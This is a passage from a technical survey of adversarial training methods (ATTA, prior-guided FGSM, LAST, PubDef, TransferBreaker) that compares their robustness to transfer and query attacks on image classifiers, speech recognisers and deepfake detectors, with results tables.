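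If a perturbation from one training pass still fools the network in the next, the developer can build on it instead of starting again from the clean image. Zheng and colleagues tested this by taking one gradient step against each successive checkpoint and keeping the accumulated perturbation. After ten passes on CIFAR-10, the perturbation raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step PGD attack. On MNIST, 40 passes matched a fresh 35-step attack.

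ATTA builds this into training. Write $\delta_{\text{old}}$ for the change saved from the previous pass. With one step per pass, the new attack is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi\Big(x + \delta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{old}}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The developer trains on the result and saves the new change for the next pass. The projection $\Pi$ limits the total change from the original image, so changes can accumulate across passes without exceeding the budget.

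Strictly speaking, ATTA is grey-box training because part of each attack comes from earlier weights, but in practice it is white-box training that starts from an old perturbation. GAT computes the whole perturbation on old weights $\theta_i$ and never adjusts it, so the attack may miss a weakness that appeared later. ATTA always computes the gradient on the current weights $\theta$ and uses the old perturbation only to set the point where the gradient is measured. This point replaces the random start in PGD and has already been through several attack steps.

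The one-input model used earlier to explain gradient masking shows why reusing changes from earlier passes can help. In that model, FGSM from the original input always moves away from the worst change, −0.1. If an attack reached −0.1 on an earlier pass and the weights have changed little since, the next gradient step would go outside the budget, so the attack stays at −0.1 and the developer doesn't need to find a good direction again. A bad start can also persist, which is one reason not to keep the same changes forever.

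### Keeping the old change useful

Reusing attacks is hard because developers usually vary the training images between passes. On CIFAR-10, the standard method pads each image with four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square, and flips half of the images from left to right. If an image of a horse was flipped in the last pass but not in this one, a change aimed at the horse's head lands on its tail.

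Zheng and colleagues solved this with inverse data augmentation. They store the change on the padded picture and record which crop and flip they applied. After the attack, they reverse the flip and put the change back in its original position. On the next pass, they apply the new crop and flip to both the picture and its stored change, so the two stay aligned.

Realigning the reused perturbations accounts for most of ATTA's success on CIFAR-10. With one attack step per epoch, ATTA reached 42.55% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD without realignment and 50.96% with it. Training without data augmentation gave 41.64% robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy to 82.53%, from 85.71% for the full method.

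The weights also change quickly early in training, which makes the first attacks useless later on. Zheng and colleagues therefore discarded all the stored changes every ten passes on CIFAR-10 and restarted from a small random change. Each reset temporarily weakens the attack. With one step per pass, they used a step size of 0.015 and a budget of 0.031, so the first attack after a reset uses only about half of the budget. Moving a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other takes more than four passes.

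In TRADES, the attack normally tries to move the network's scores away from its scores on the clean image, which change whenever the weights do. Switching to an attack loss that uses the correct label, which stays fixed, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with one-step ATTA from 52.08% to 54.50%.

ATTA computes fewer gradients but has to store the adversarial changes to each training image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 4,800 values each after padding, so the changes take up about a gigabyte at four bytes per value. ImageNet has more than a million larger images, so the same approach would take hundreds of gigabytes, although storing the changes at lower precision would reduce that.

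### How much ATTA gains

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-34-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Zheng and colleagues ran everything on the same type of graphics card.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 87.49% | 47.07% | 46.77% | 2,027 minutes |
| ATTA, one step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 48.18% | 134 minutes |
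| ATTA, ten steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 52.6% | 690 minutes |
| TRADES, ten steps | 84.13% | 56.6% | 55.36% | 2,028 minutes |
| TRADES with ATTA, one step | 85.04% | 54.50% | 52.66% | 199 minutes |
| TRADES with ATTA, three steps | 84.23% | 56.36% | 54.85% | 320 minutes |
| TRADES with ATTA, ten steps | 83.67% | 57.34% | 56.39% | 752 minutes |

One-step ATTA appears to be 15 times faster than PGD training and more robust, but the training schedules differ. ATTA ran for 40 passes over the data, while the PGD and TRADES baselines used the settings recommended in their original papers.

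The ten-step version of ATTA helps separate the two effects. It computes as many attack gradients per image in each pass as ten-step PGD training, yet it took about a third of the time. So a speedup of about three times comes from things other than reusing attacks, probably mostly the shorter schedule. Going from ten steps to one made ATTA about five times faster again, which is a fairer estimate of how much time reuse saves.

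The schedule may also explain some of the accuracy gain. Leslie Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that PGD-trained networks lose robustness if training goes on too long, and that stopping early can help as much as more complicated methods. With a short schedule and a smaller network, Wong and colleagues' seven-step PGD run reached 50.7%, close to ATTA's 50.96%. With the TRADES loss, which gives a much stronger baseline, one-step ATTA was about two percentage points less robust than ten-step training, and three-step ATTA roughly matched it in a sixth of the time.

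Stronger attacks also reduce ATTA's lead. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the one-step ATTA network's accuracy by 2.8 points and the PGD-trained network's by only 0.3, which cut the gap from 3.9 points to 1.4. Running 20-step PGD from 20 random starts lowered the ATTA network's accuracy to 48.48%. These drops are small compared with the collapse of an FGSM-trained network, so most of the robustness is real. Zheng and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which would probably give lower figures for every network in the table.

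On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, one-step ATTA reached 96.31% accuracy under 40-step PGD after 297 seconds of training, while 40-step PGD training reached 96.21% after 3,933 seconds. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where Zheng and colleagues used a budget of only 2/255 and compared two-step ATTA with "Free" adversarial training. Free training, developed by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was about the same (43.51% for ATTA and 43.40% for Free), but ATTA's clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower. ATTA took 97 hours on one graphics card, while Free took about 50 hours on four cards of another type.

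Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) had already tried the basic idea in *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*. They noticed that the early steps of a multi-step attack reveal most of a network's weaknesses, so they trained on unfinished attacks. In each pass through the training data, they took one attack step and carried the result into the next pass, resetting every 20 passes. Each step used a tenth of the budget, so an attack needed ten passes to reach full size.

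Against a 30-step attack similar to PGD but without a random start, a network trained with this method reached 94.04% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 93.51% for one trained on the full 30-step attack. Each training pass took 19 seconds instead of 142. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of small clothing pictures, the method reached 66.03%, compared with 70.75% for the full attack. Zheng and colleagues later added the measurements of transfer between passes and the realignment that made the idea work on CIFAR-10.

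### Better starting points for FGSM

Later researchers used attacks from earlier in training mainly to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness in single-step training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues tracked how often the training attacks fooled the network. With FGSM training, this rate dropped sharply just as robustness collapsed. With two-step PGD training, robustness did not collapse in 110 epochs. The second PGD step is an FGSM step that starts from an attacked image instead of a random point, so the team looked for a way to get such a starting point without computing another gradient.

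They tried three. FGSM-BP takes the changes from the previous batch, FGSM-EP takes each image's own change from the previous pass, and FGSM-MEP keeps a running total of each image's gradient signs over all previous passes. All three also penalize differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the finished attack:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda\, \big\| f_\theta(x + \delta_{\text{adv}}) - f_\theta(x + \delta_{\text{start}}) \big\|_2^2$$

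This method trains the network to produce similar outputs for old and new attacks. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. Each run took 73 minutes.

| Starting point | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 83.15% | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| Previous pass (FGSM-EP) | 82.75% | 47.94% | 46.83% |
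| All previous passes (FGSM-MEP) | 81.72% | 49.00% | 49.00% |

None of the three collapsed, and these figures were measured under AutoAttack, so they are much better evidence than GAT's $A_w$ or ATTA's PGD results. They are consistent with the 49.89% for the prior-guided method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which is about half a point below PGD training with averaged weights.

FGSM-BP scored within half a point of the version that matches each change to its own image. This is surprising because FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's changes, so a change computed for a truck may become the starting point for a horse. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, mismatched crops and flips alone lowered ATTA's score by more than eight points. FGSM-BP's extra penalty may explain the difference, since ATTA with the standard loss has none. The result shows that a useful starting point doesn't have to come from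 the same image, and FGSM-BP needs to store only one batch of changes.

A follow-up, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), still starts from old attacks but also combines the weights of earlier versions of the network, so both the attack and the defence reuse results from earlier in training.

### Old weights in the defence

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learn from the Past*, went further and used past weights only for the defence. Their method, LAST, computes each attack on the current weights $\theta_i$, so it is white-box training. It then applies the weight update to the previous weights $\theta_{i-1}$ and moves the current weights most of the way to the result:

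$$\tilde{\omega} = \theta_{i-1} - \beta\, g, \qquad \theta_{i+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\theta_i + \gamma\, \tilde{\omega}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, computed at the previous weights, $\beta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. Liu, Gao and colleagues argue that the previous weights make a better base for the defence because they are less sensitive to an attack designed for the current weights.

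LAST was added to three single-step methods, and each version was trained with three random seeds. The table gives average results for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 83.56% | 41.80% | 7.32% |
| The same with LAST | 81.70% | 42.11% | 8.13% |
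| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 43.17% | 9.04% |
| The same with LAST | 79.18% | 43.31% | 10.22% |
| Fast-BAT | 82.01% | 45.51% | 10.98% |
| The same with LAST | 79.72% | 45.54% | 12.23% |

At the training budget, the gains are between 0.03 and 0.31 points, smaller than the variation between seeds, and clean accuracy falls by about two points. The gains are clearer at 16/255, but the network classifies only about one image in ten correctly there, so it offers little protection. LAST adds only about 3% to the training time, and it reduced the variation between seeds in the AutoAttack results at 8/255 for two of the three methods.

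There is also reason to doubt the explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks keep most of their strength across a whole pass over the data, and in LAST the two sets of weights are only one batch apart. An attack on one should work almost equally well on the other. Rearranging the update suggests a simpler cause:

$$\theta_{i+1} - \theta_i = -\gamma\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i-1}) - \gamma\beta\, g$$

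Each update reverses 80% of the previous move before following the new gradient. If the gradient stayed the same from batch to batch, the weights would move at only 44% of the speed of an ordinary update with the same learning rate. Slower, damped updates could make training steadier even if the older weights give no special protection. A comparison with ordinary training at a lower learning rate would help tell the two explanations apart.

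## Training against attacks on publicly available models

GAT and ATTA reuse old weights or old attacks from the training run itself, mainly to reduce computation or make training steadier. PubDef and TransferBreaker instead assume that if a model's owner keeps its weights secret and limits queries, most attackers will have to work from models that anyone can download. Both methods therefore train against attacks on those public models. PubDef does this for image classifiers, as a more targeted successor to Ensemble Adversarial Training, and TransferBreaker does it for private speech recognisers built from public ones.

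### The assumed attacker

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, argued that white-box training gives up too much clean accuracy to stop an attacker who is unrealistically powerful. Owners have other ways to make attacks harder. They can keep the weights secret, return only the label, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. None of these stops someone who makes an adversarial image on a downloaded model and sends the finished image to the target. The team therefore trained its network against that attack alone. Its attacker:

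- has every public model trained for the same task, including the weights;
- cannot train or fine-tune a network, for lack of data, skill or money;
- can send finished adversarial images to the target, but cannot run a query attack.

The last condition suits systems such as login checks and malware filters, where one failed attempt may expose the attacker.

Attackers can use public models to craft attacks that also work on private ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images altered to fool a group of public CLIP models, which match pictures with text, also manipulated closed commercial systems. A screenshot of an altered image was enough to mislead reverse image search. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes the same risk for models that read brain signals, when an owner adapts a public model and keeps the adapted version private.

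The assumption that attackers can't train a network is less justified. Google had published the weights of the classifier that Gmail used to route attachments to malware scanners, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled it in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They then tested retrained versions with secret weights. Attacks made on one substitute model worked much less often against these versions, but an attacker who trained several substitutes regained most of the lost success rate.

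### A game with a finite list of attacks

In PubDef's setting, the attacker chooses a public model and an attack algorithm. With $s$ models and $a$ algorithms, there are only $s \times a$ possible attacks, so Sitawarin and colleagues could treat the problem as a game between attacker and defender.

In the simple version, the defender trains a separate network against each attack and picks one at random for each incoming image. The team tried this with four public models and PGD as the only algorithm, and measured each defended network's accuracy under each attack. Linear programming finds the best mix of choices for each side in a finite game like this. If both sides use their best mix, the defender classifies 73.0% of the attacked images correctly.

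The defender does better by training one network on all the attacks:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{s \cdot a} \pi_i\, L(\theta, x + \delta_i, y)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change attack $i$ makes to the image, and $\pi_i$ is the weight the defender gives that attack. With equal weights, a single network reached 90.4% to 96.3% against each of the four attacks. The defender in this version can choose any weights $\theta$, and no known algorithm efficiently finds the best choices for both sides, so the team tried three approximations: picking one attack at random at each training step, training on all of them together, and giving more weight to the attacks that currently did the most damage.

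Like ensemble training, PubDef uses fixed sources, but it doesn't use the network's own gradients to generate attacks. Its loss covers only a short list of specific changes to the input and doesn't directly limit the damage from any others.

### One source for each kind of training

Training against every public model would take too long, so the developer has to choose a few. Sitawarin and colleagues expected varied sources to work best, and found that the way a source had been trained mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups:

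- ordinary models;
- models adversarially trained with the per-pixel ($\ell_\infty$) limit;
- models adversarially trained with the $\ell_2$ limit on the total change;
- models trained to cope with corrupted images, such as noisy ones.

For CIFAR-10, they used one source model from each group. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used three sources because they found hardly any public models with $\ell_2$ training. They started with the most robust model in each group, plus an arbitrary ordinary one, trained PubDef against them, and then attacked the result from every public model on their list. If another model in a group did more damage than the chosen source, they swapped it in and trained again. CIFAR-10 needed no swap, and the other two datasets needed one each.

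The choice matters a great deal. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under the most damaging transfer attack when the developer leaves out one group.

| Sources used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| No ordinary model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| No $\ell_\infty$ model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| No $\ell_2$ model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
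| No corruption-trained model | 94.9% | 56.9% |

In each case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Sources picked at random, without regard to group, gave an average robust accuracy of 62.9%, which is worse than ordinary white-box training does against the same attacks. One random source from each group gave 77.3%. Once every group was present, going from four sources to as many as 24 raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

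Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that so few sources are enough because transfer attacks from similar models cluster in a small part of the space of allowed changes. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they measured the cosine similarity between all the attacks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.24 for attacks from different $\ell_2$-trained models and 0.23 for those from different $\ell_\infty$-trained models. In the three images they examined more closely, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among attacks from each group, although a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

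This explanation fits attacks from ordinary models poorly. Their average similarity was only 0.04, yet PubDef resists them well after training on a single ordinary source. Part of the protection seems to come from the other groups, since training against just one corruption-trained model gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from ordinary models.

### Results against 264 transfer attacks

The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, for 264 attacks. Half of the models had ordinary training and half had some kind of robust training. The algorithms included the momentum and translation-invariant attacks that later researchers had used against ensemble training. PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, all made with ten-step PGD.

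Sitawarin and colleagues compared PubDef with the best white-box adversarially trained model of the same architecture on RobustBench. The architecture was WideResNet-34-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy in the table is the network's accuracy under whichever of the 264 attacks lowered it the most.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
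| CIFAR-10, white-box training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, white-box training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, white-box training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

An undefended network has a clean accuracy of 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and 80.4% on ImageNet, and PubDef keeps nearly all of it. PubDef also generalizes well to attacks it wasn't trained on. Adding unfamiliar source models and attack algorithms to the evaluation lowered robust accuracy by less than two percentage points on each CIFAR dataset and by 7.6 points on ImageNet.

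The comparison is most reliable on CIFAR-10, where the white-box-trained baseline isn't one of the source models used to create the attacks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the baseline appears to be on the list of sources, so the "transfer" attack that lowered its accuracy most may have used its own gradients. The baseline lost 16.5 points under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.0 on CIFAR-100 and 26.8 on ImageNet. If the attacks did use the baseline's own gradients, the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results are a fair test for an owner who downloads a robust model and deploys it unchanged. An owner who trained a private model would face only transferred attacks and would probably do better than the table suggests.

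PubDef's lead on CIFAR-100 is also smaller against the strongest competitor, TRS, a defence that combines several networks and trains them to have different gradients. TRS reached 39.1% when paired with adversarial training, 11.7 points below PubDef.

PubDef's ImageNet score depends partly on the training loss. Picking one attack at random at each step gave 58.6%, while weighting the attacks by their current damage gave the 63.0% in the table. The team tried several losses and reported the best, which favours PubDef slightly.

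The test also lets the attacker choose only one source model and one algorithm for the whole test set. The assumed attacker may send more than one image, so trying several attacks on each test image would probably succeed more often. But combining source models in one attack didn't help in the team's tests. They built three groups of four public models and ran all 11 algorithms on each group, and PubDef still classified 91.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest of these 33 attacks. They left more advanced ways of combining models to later work.

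White-box training has since narrowed the gap in clean accuracy. The large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 is only 2.4 points less accurate than PubDef on clean CIFAR-10 images, though many model owners couldn't afford to train one like it.

### White-box and query attacks on PubDef

An attacker who has PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to 0% by running white-box PGD for enough steps. This is unsurprising, because the network never trained against attacks computed from its own gradients.

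Query attacks are nearly as effective against PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues used Square, the random-search attack from AutoAttack, with 1,000 queries per image. PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the white-box-trained network. The figures were 32.3% and 57.6% on ImageNet, and 0.3% and 41.0% on CIFAR-100, where an undefended network kept 1.8%.

Returning only labels makes query attacks harder, but PubDef can still be easier to fool than a white-box-trained network. HopSkipJump, a query attack that needs no scores, was run on both with a limit of 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, it fooled PubDef with a change to the image less than a third the size of the one it needed for the white-box-trained network. On ImageNet, the two were almost equally hard to fool this way.

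PubDef therefore relies on a separate defence against query-based attacks. This defence, from *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), adds a little random noise to every image the model receives. Square keeps or discards each change by comparing the scores before and after it. The noise also shifts the scores, so the attack sometimes keeps useless changes and discards good ones. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at different noise strengths, given as standard deviations.

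| Training | Noise | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| White-box | none | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| White-box | 0.01 | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| White-box | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | none | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
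| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With the stronger noise, PubDef is slightly more accurate under attack than white-box training. But its advantage in clean accuracy falls from 10.8 points to 3.9, because noise of this size barely affects the white-box-trained network. Most of the protection also comes from the noise itself, which raises even an undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%.

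These figures come from an ordinary Square attack. An attacker who knows about the noise can cancel some of it by sending the same image several times and averaging the scores, but this takes more queries, so the defence still helps. Qin and colleagues found that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is compared with the changes the attacker makes while searching, even against adaptive attacks. They fine-tuned networks on noisy images so that defenders could add more noise without losing as much clean accuracy.

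Noise can also fail when the attacker doesn't adapt to it. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, tested noise on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.05. At a strength of 0.01, the noise reduced Square's success rate within 1,000 queries only from 99.4% to 80.5%. Their own defence, which changes the returned scores to mislead the attacker about which direction to search in, cut the rate to 30.7% without changing any predicted labels. An owner could combine this kind of defence with PubDef, but almost a third of the attacks on the test network still succeeded.

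### What PubDef costs

PubDef can be cheaper to train than a white-box defence, because the developer makes all the attacks once, before training starts, and can reuse them for every later version of the network. Let $T$ be the time that white-box adversarial training takes for one pass over the data, and $N$ the number of passes. Sitawarin and colleagues put PubDef's training time at about

$$16T + 0.2NT$$

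compared with $NT$ for white-box training. The first term covers ten-step attacks from four sources, with four versions of every training image from each source. For 50 passes, PubDef takes $26T$ and white-box training $50T$. The saving grows with longer runs, and disappears below 20 passes. The second term applies when each step trains on one randomly chosen attack, so a loss that uses all the attacks should take longer.

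A developer short of time or storage can make one version of each attack instead of four. This cuts the first term to $4T$, and it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet.

The team says the method shouldn't be used if the model runs on customers' own devices, because someone can extract the weights and mount a white-box attack. The same applies if a well-funded attacker may assemble a dataset, label it by hand or with the target model's answers, and train a private source model. The team tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

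### Private speech recognisers built from public ones

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the attacker has an especially good source model. Companies often fine-tune a public speech recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper, by training it further on their own recordings. They keep the fine-tuned model private, but the attacker can download the base model it started from.

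The team fine-tuned each of four public models separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of speech per language, to produce 12 private models. The attacker adds faint noise to a recording to make the public base model transcribe it wrongly, then gives the altered recording to the private model without having queried it before. The speech must stay at least 27 decibels louder than the noise, so the noise carries at most about 1/500 of the energy of the speech.

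Transcript quality is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of words the model got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many words. Under one attack, the model transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching, a fluent result that a reader could not tell was wrong from the transcript alone.

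After ordinary fine-tuning, the private models had an average word error rate of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% under attack. More fine-tuning data helped only slightly. For two models trained on up to 1,000 hours of Polish speech, the error rate under attack was about 82%, four or five points lower than at 30 hours.

### Attacks on the base or on the target

The obvious remedy is white-box adversarial training during fine-tuning, which Nafez and colleagues call Standard-AFT (adversarial fine-tuning). The developer computes each attack on the current weights of the private model. The alternative, Base-AFT, computes it on the frozen public model. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights of the private target and $\theta_b$ for those of the base. Standard-AFT looks for weights that minimize

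$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_t, x+\delta, y)$$

and Base-AFT for weights that minimize

$$L(\theta_t, x+\delta_b, y), \qquad \text{where } \delta_b = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_b, x+\delta, y)$$

An approximation for small changes shows how the two differ. Let $g_t$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the two models' losses with respect to the recording. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss rises by about $g_t \cdot \delta$. The worst change for the target moves every audio sample by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_t$, so Standard-AFT minimizes approximately

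$$L(\theta_t, x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_{t,i}|$$

The attacker in Base-AFT has only the base model and moves each sample in the direction of the sign of $g_b$. Putting that change into the target's loss gives

$$L(\theta_t, x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_i g_{t,i}\, \text{sign}(g_{b,i})$$

Standard-AFT has to reduce the target model's sensitivity in every direction, while Base-AFT only has to stop the loss from rising in the one direction given by the base model's gradient.

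The effects of an attack built on a public model can cancel out on the target model, as in the three-input classifier described earlier. Base-AFT then has nothing to correct, even though an attacker with the target's gradients could do serious damage.

The extra term in Standard-AFT is always at least as large as the one in Base-AFT. If training could bring it close to zero, attacks from the base model would fail too, and Base-AFT would have no advantage. In these experiments, it stayed far from zero. Nafez and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since a recogniser makes a long series of predictions and Whisper chooses each one from more than 50,000 possible tokens. To check whether Standard-AFT needed more training, they doubled the number of passes. On Polish, this lowered Whisper Medium's error rate under attacks from the base model from 44.0% to 41.5%, while Base-AFT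 reached 22.4% with half as many passes. The gap might still narrow with much more data or larger models, which the team didn't try for this comparison.

The table gives averages over all 12 private models. Full TransferBreaker adds two further components to Base-AFT, explained below.

| Training | Clean speech | Attack made on the public base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
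| Standard-AFT | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Against this attacker, most of the improvement comes from the choice of source. Base-AFT averaged 27.3% on the nine models where the team tested it, compared with 42.6% for Standard-AFT and 28.4% for the full method. It also made fewer errors on clean speech than either. An owner sure that attackers would use only the public base model would have no reason to add anything to Base-AFT.

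### When the attacker copies the defence

That confidence is hard to justify, because the attacker can fine-tune the public model too. Nafez and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the whole defence but has neither the private model nor its training data. The attacker builds a surrogate for the private model by training the same public base with the same procedure on different recordings. For Polish and Portuguese, the surrogates trained on audiobooks, while the private models had trained on sentences read aloud by volunteers. The attacker then creates the noise using the surrogate and applies it against the private model.

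The next table shows average word error rates for three kinds of attacker. The first two rows cover six Polish and Portuguese models, and the last row covers four of those six.

| Attack made on | Base-AFT | Standard-AFT | Full TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public base model | 23.0% | 37.6% | 24.0% |
| A surrogate trained with the same defence | 56.7% | 45.0% | 43.1% |
| The private model itself | 65.6% | 57.6% | 57.8% |

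Base-AFT goes from the best of the three to clearly the worst, and the approximation above shows why. Base-AFT has trained the private model against perturbations in the direction $\text{sign}(g_b)$, but the surrogate has had the same training, so its gradient no longer points that way. It points towards weaknesses that Base-AFT leaves behind, and the private model is likely to share many of them because it started from the same weights and learned in the same way. Fenaux and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where defended surrogates were on average better than undefended ones at attacking defended targets.

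The full method's lead over Standard-AFT shrinks from 13.6 points to 1.9. Nafez and colleagues gave no error bars, because repeating the training would have taken too much computing, so a difference that small could be chance. A stronger attack, made using six checkpoints of the surrogate at once, raised the full method's error rate on Polish by about two more points.

The results also show roughly how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. On the four models in the last row of the table, the full method's error rate was 25.9% when the attacker had only the public base. Knowing the defence and training a surrogate on other recordings raised it to 44.6%. Training the surrogate on the private model's own data raised it to 49.1%, and having the actual weights to 57.8%. The largest increase came from knowledge that the owner can't count on keeping secret, because the team has published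 the method and its code.

### Mixing the two gradients

Resisting a good surrogate takes some general robustness as well as robustness to the base model's attacks. TransferBreaker tries to get it with HybridGrad, an attack that combines gradients from the public base and the current private model. At step $j$ of $n$, counting from 1, it moves along a running total of

$$\left(1 - \gamma\frac{j}{n}\right)\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|_1} + \gamma\frac{j}{n}\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}$$

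The divisions put the two gradients on the same scale. With ten steps and $\gamma = 0.5$, the base model's share falls from 95% at the first step to 50% at the last. HybridGrad is meant to find changes that damage both models, because a weakness that the private model inherits from the base model is likely to survive in a surrogate too. For each training example, the developer chooses at random between a HybridGrad attack and one made on the base model alone.

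The other component is a penalty on the distance between two internal representations, the private model's for the attacked recording and the frozen base model's for the clean one:

$$\frac{1}{d}\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $h_t(x+\delta)$ and $h_b(x)$ are the outputs of the two models' encoders, the parts that process the sound before the model writes any text, and $d$ is the number of values in each output. The base model stays fixed, so training can't minimize the penalty by making the outputs for all recordings alike.

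The team tested the components separately on the same six models.

| Training | Attack made on the public base | Attack made on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Base-AFT | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Base-AFT with the penalty | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Base-AFT with Standard-AFT | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| Base-AFT with HybridGrad | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 24.0% | 43.1% |

HybridGrad provides nearly all of the protection against surrogates but makes the model somewhat weaker against attacks from the public base. The penalty recovers most of that loss. Adding Standard-AFT to Base-AFT protects against surrogates almost as well as adding HybridGrad does. Using the private model's current gradients in some of the training attacks seems to matter most. The way of mixing them makes a smaller difference, mostly against attacks from the base.

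Using those gradients also removes PubDef's computational savings. A developer using Base-AFT alone could compute the attacks in advance because the base model never changes. HybridGrad attacks depend on the private model's current weights, so the developer has to generate new ones throughout training, with gradients from two models at each step. On the same graphics card, one pass over 30 hours of speech with Whisper Medium took 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 hours for Standard-AFT and 5.20 hours for TransferBreaker.

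## When the attacker uses a model the defence never saw

Base-AFT went from the best of the three defences to the worst once the attacker replaced the public base model with a fine-tuned surrogate. Any defence trained on attacks generated from other models runs this risk, because the attacker can choose a source model with a different architecture, different training data or its own defence. PubDef performed well against attacks from image classifiers it had not trained on. Studies that change more about the attacker have less encouraging results, and most of them still use weaker source models than an attacker could download.

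### Deepfake detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five networks that try to tell real faces from AI-altered ones. They attacked the detectors with FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, all with a budget of 9/255. FPBA is designed to fool detectors of AI-generated images by changing both the pixels and the frequency patterns of an image. All five detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, which contains real faces and fakes made by four methods. The attacked images came from that dataset and from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes were made by a different method.

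The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over detectors and attacks. "Architecture" compares the attacker's source model with the target.

| Training attacks | Familiar dataset, same architecture | Familiar dataset, different architecture | New dataset, same architecture | New dataset, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
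| PGD, from the detector's own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, from several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

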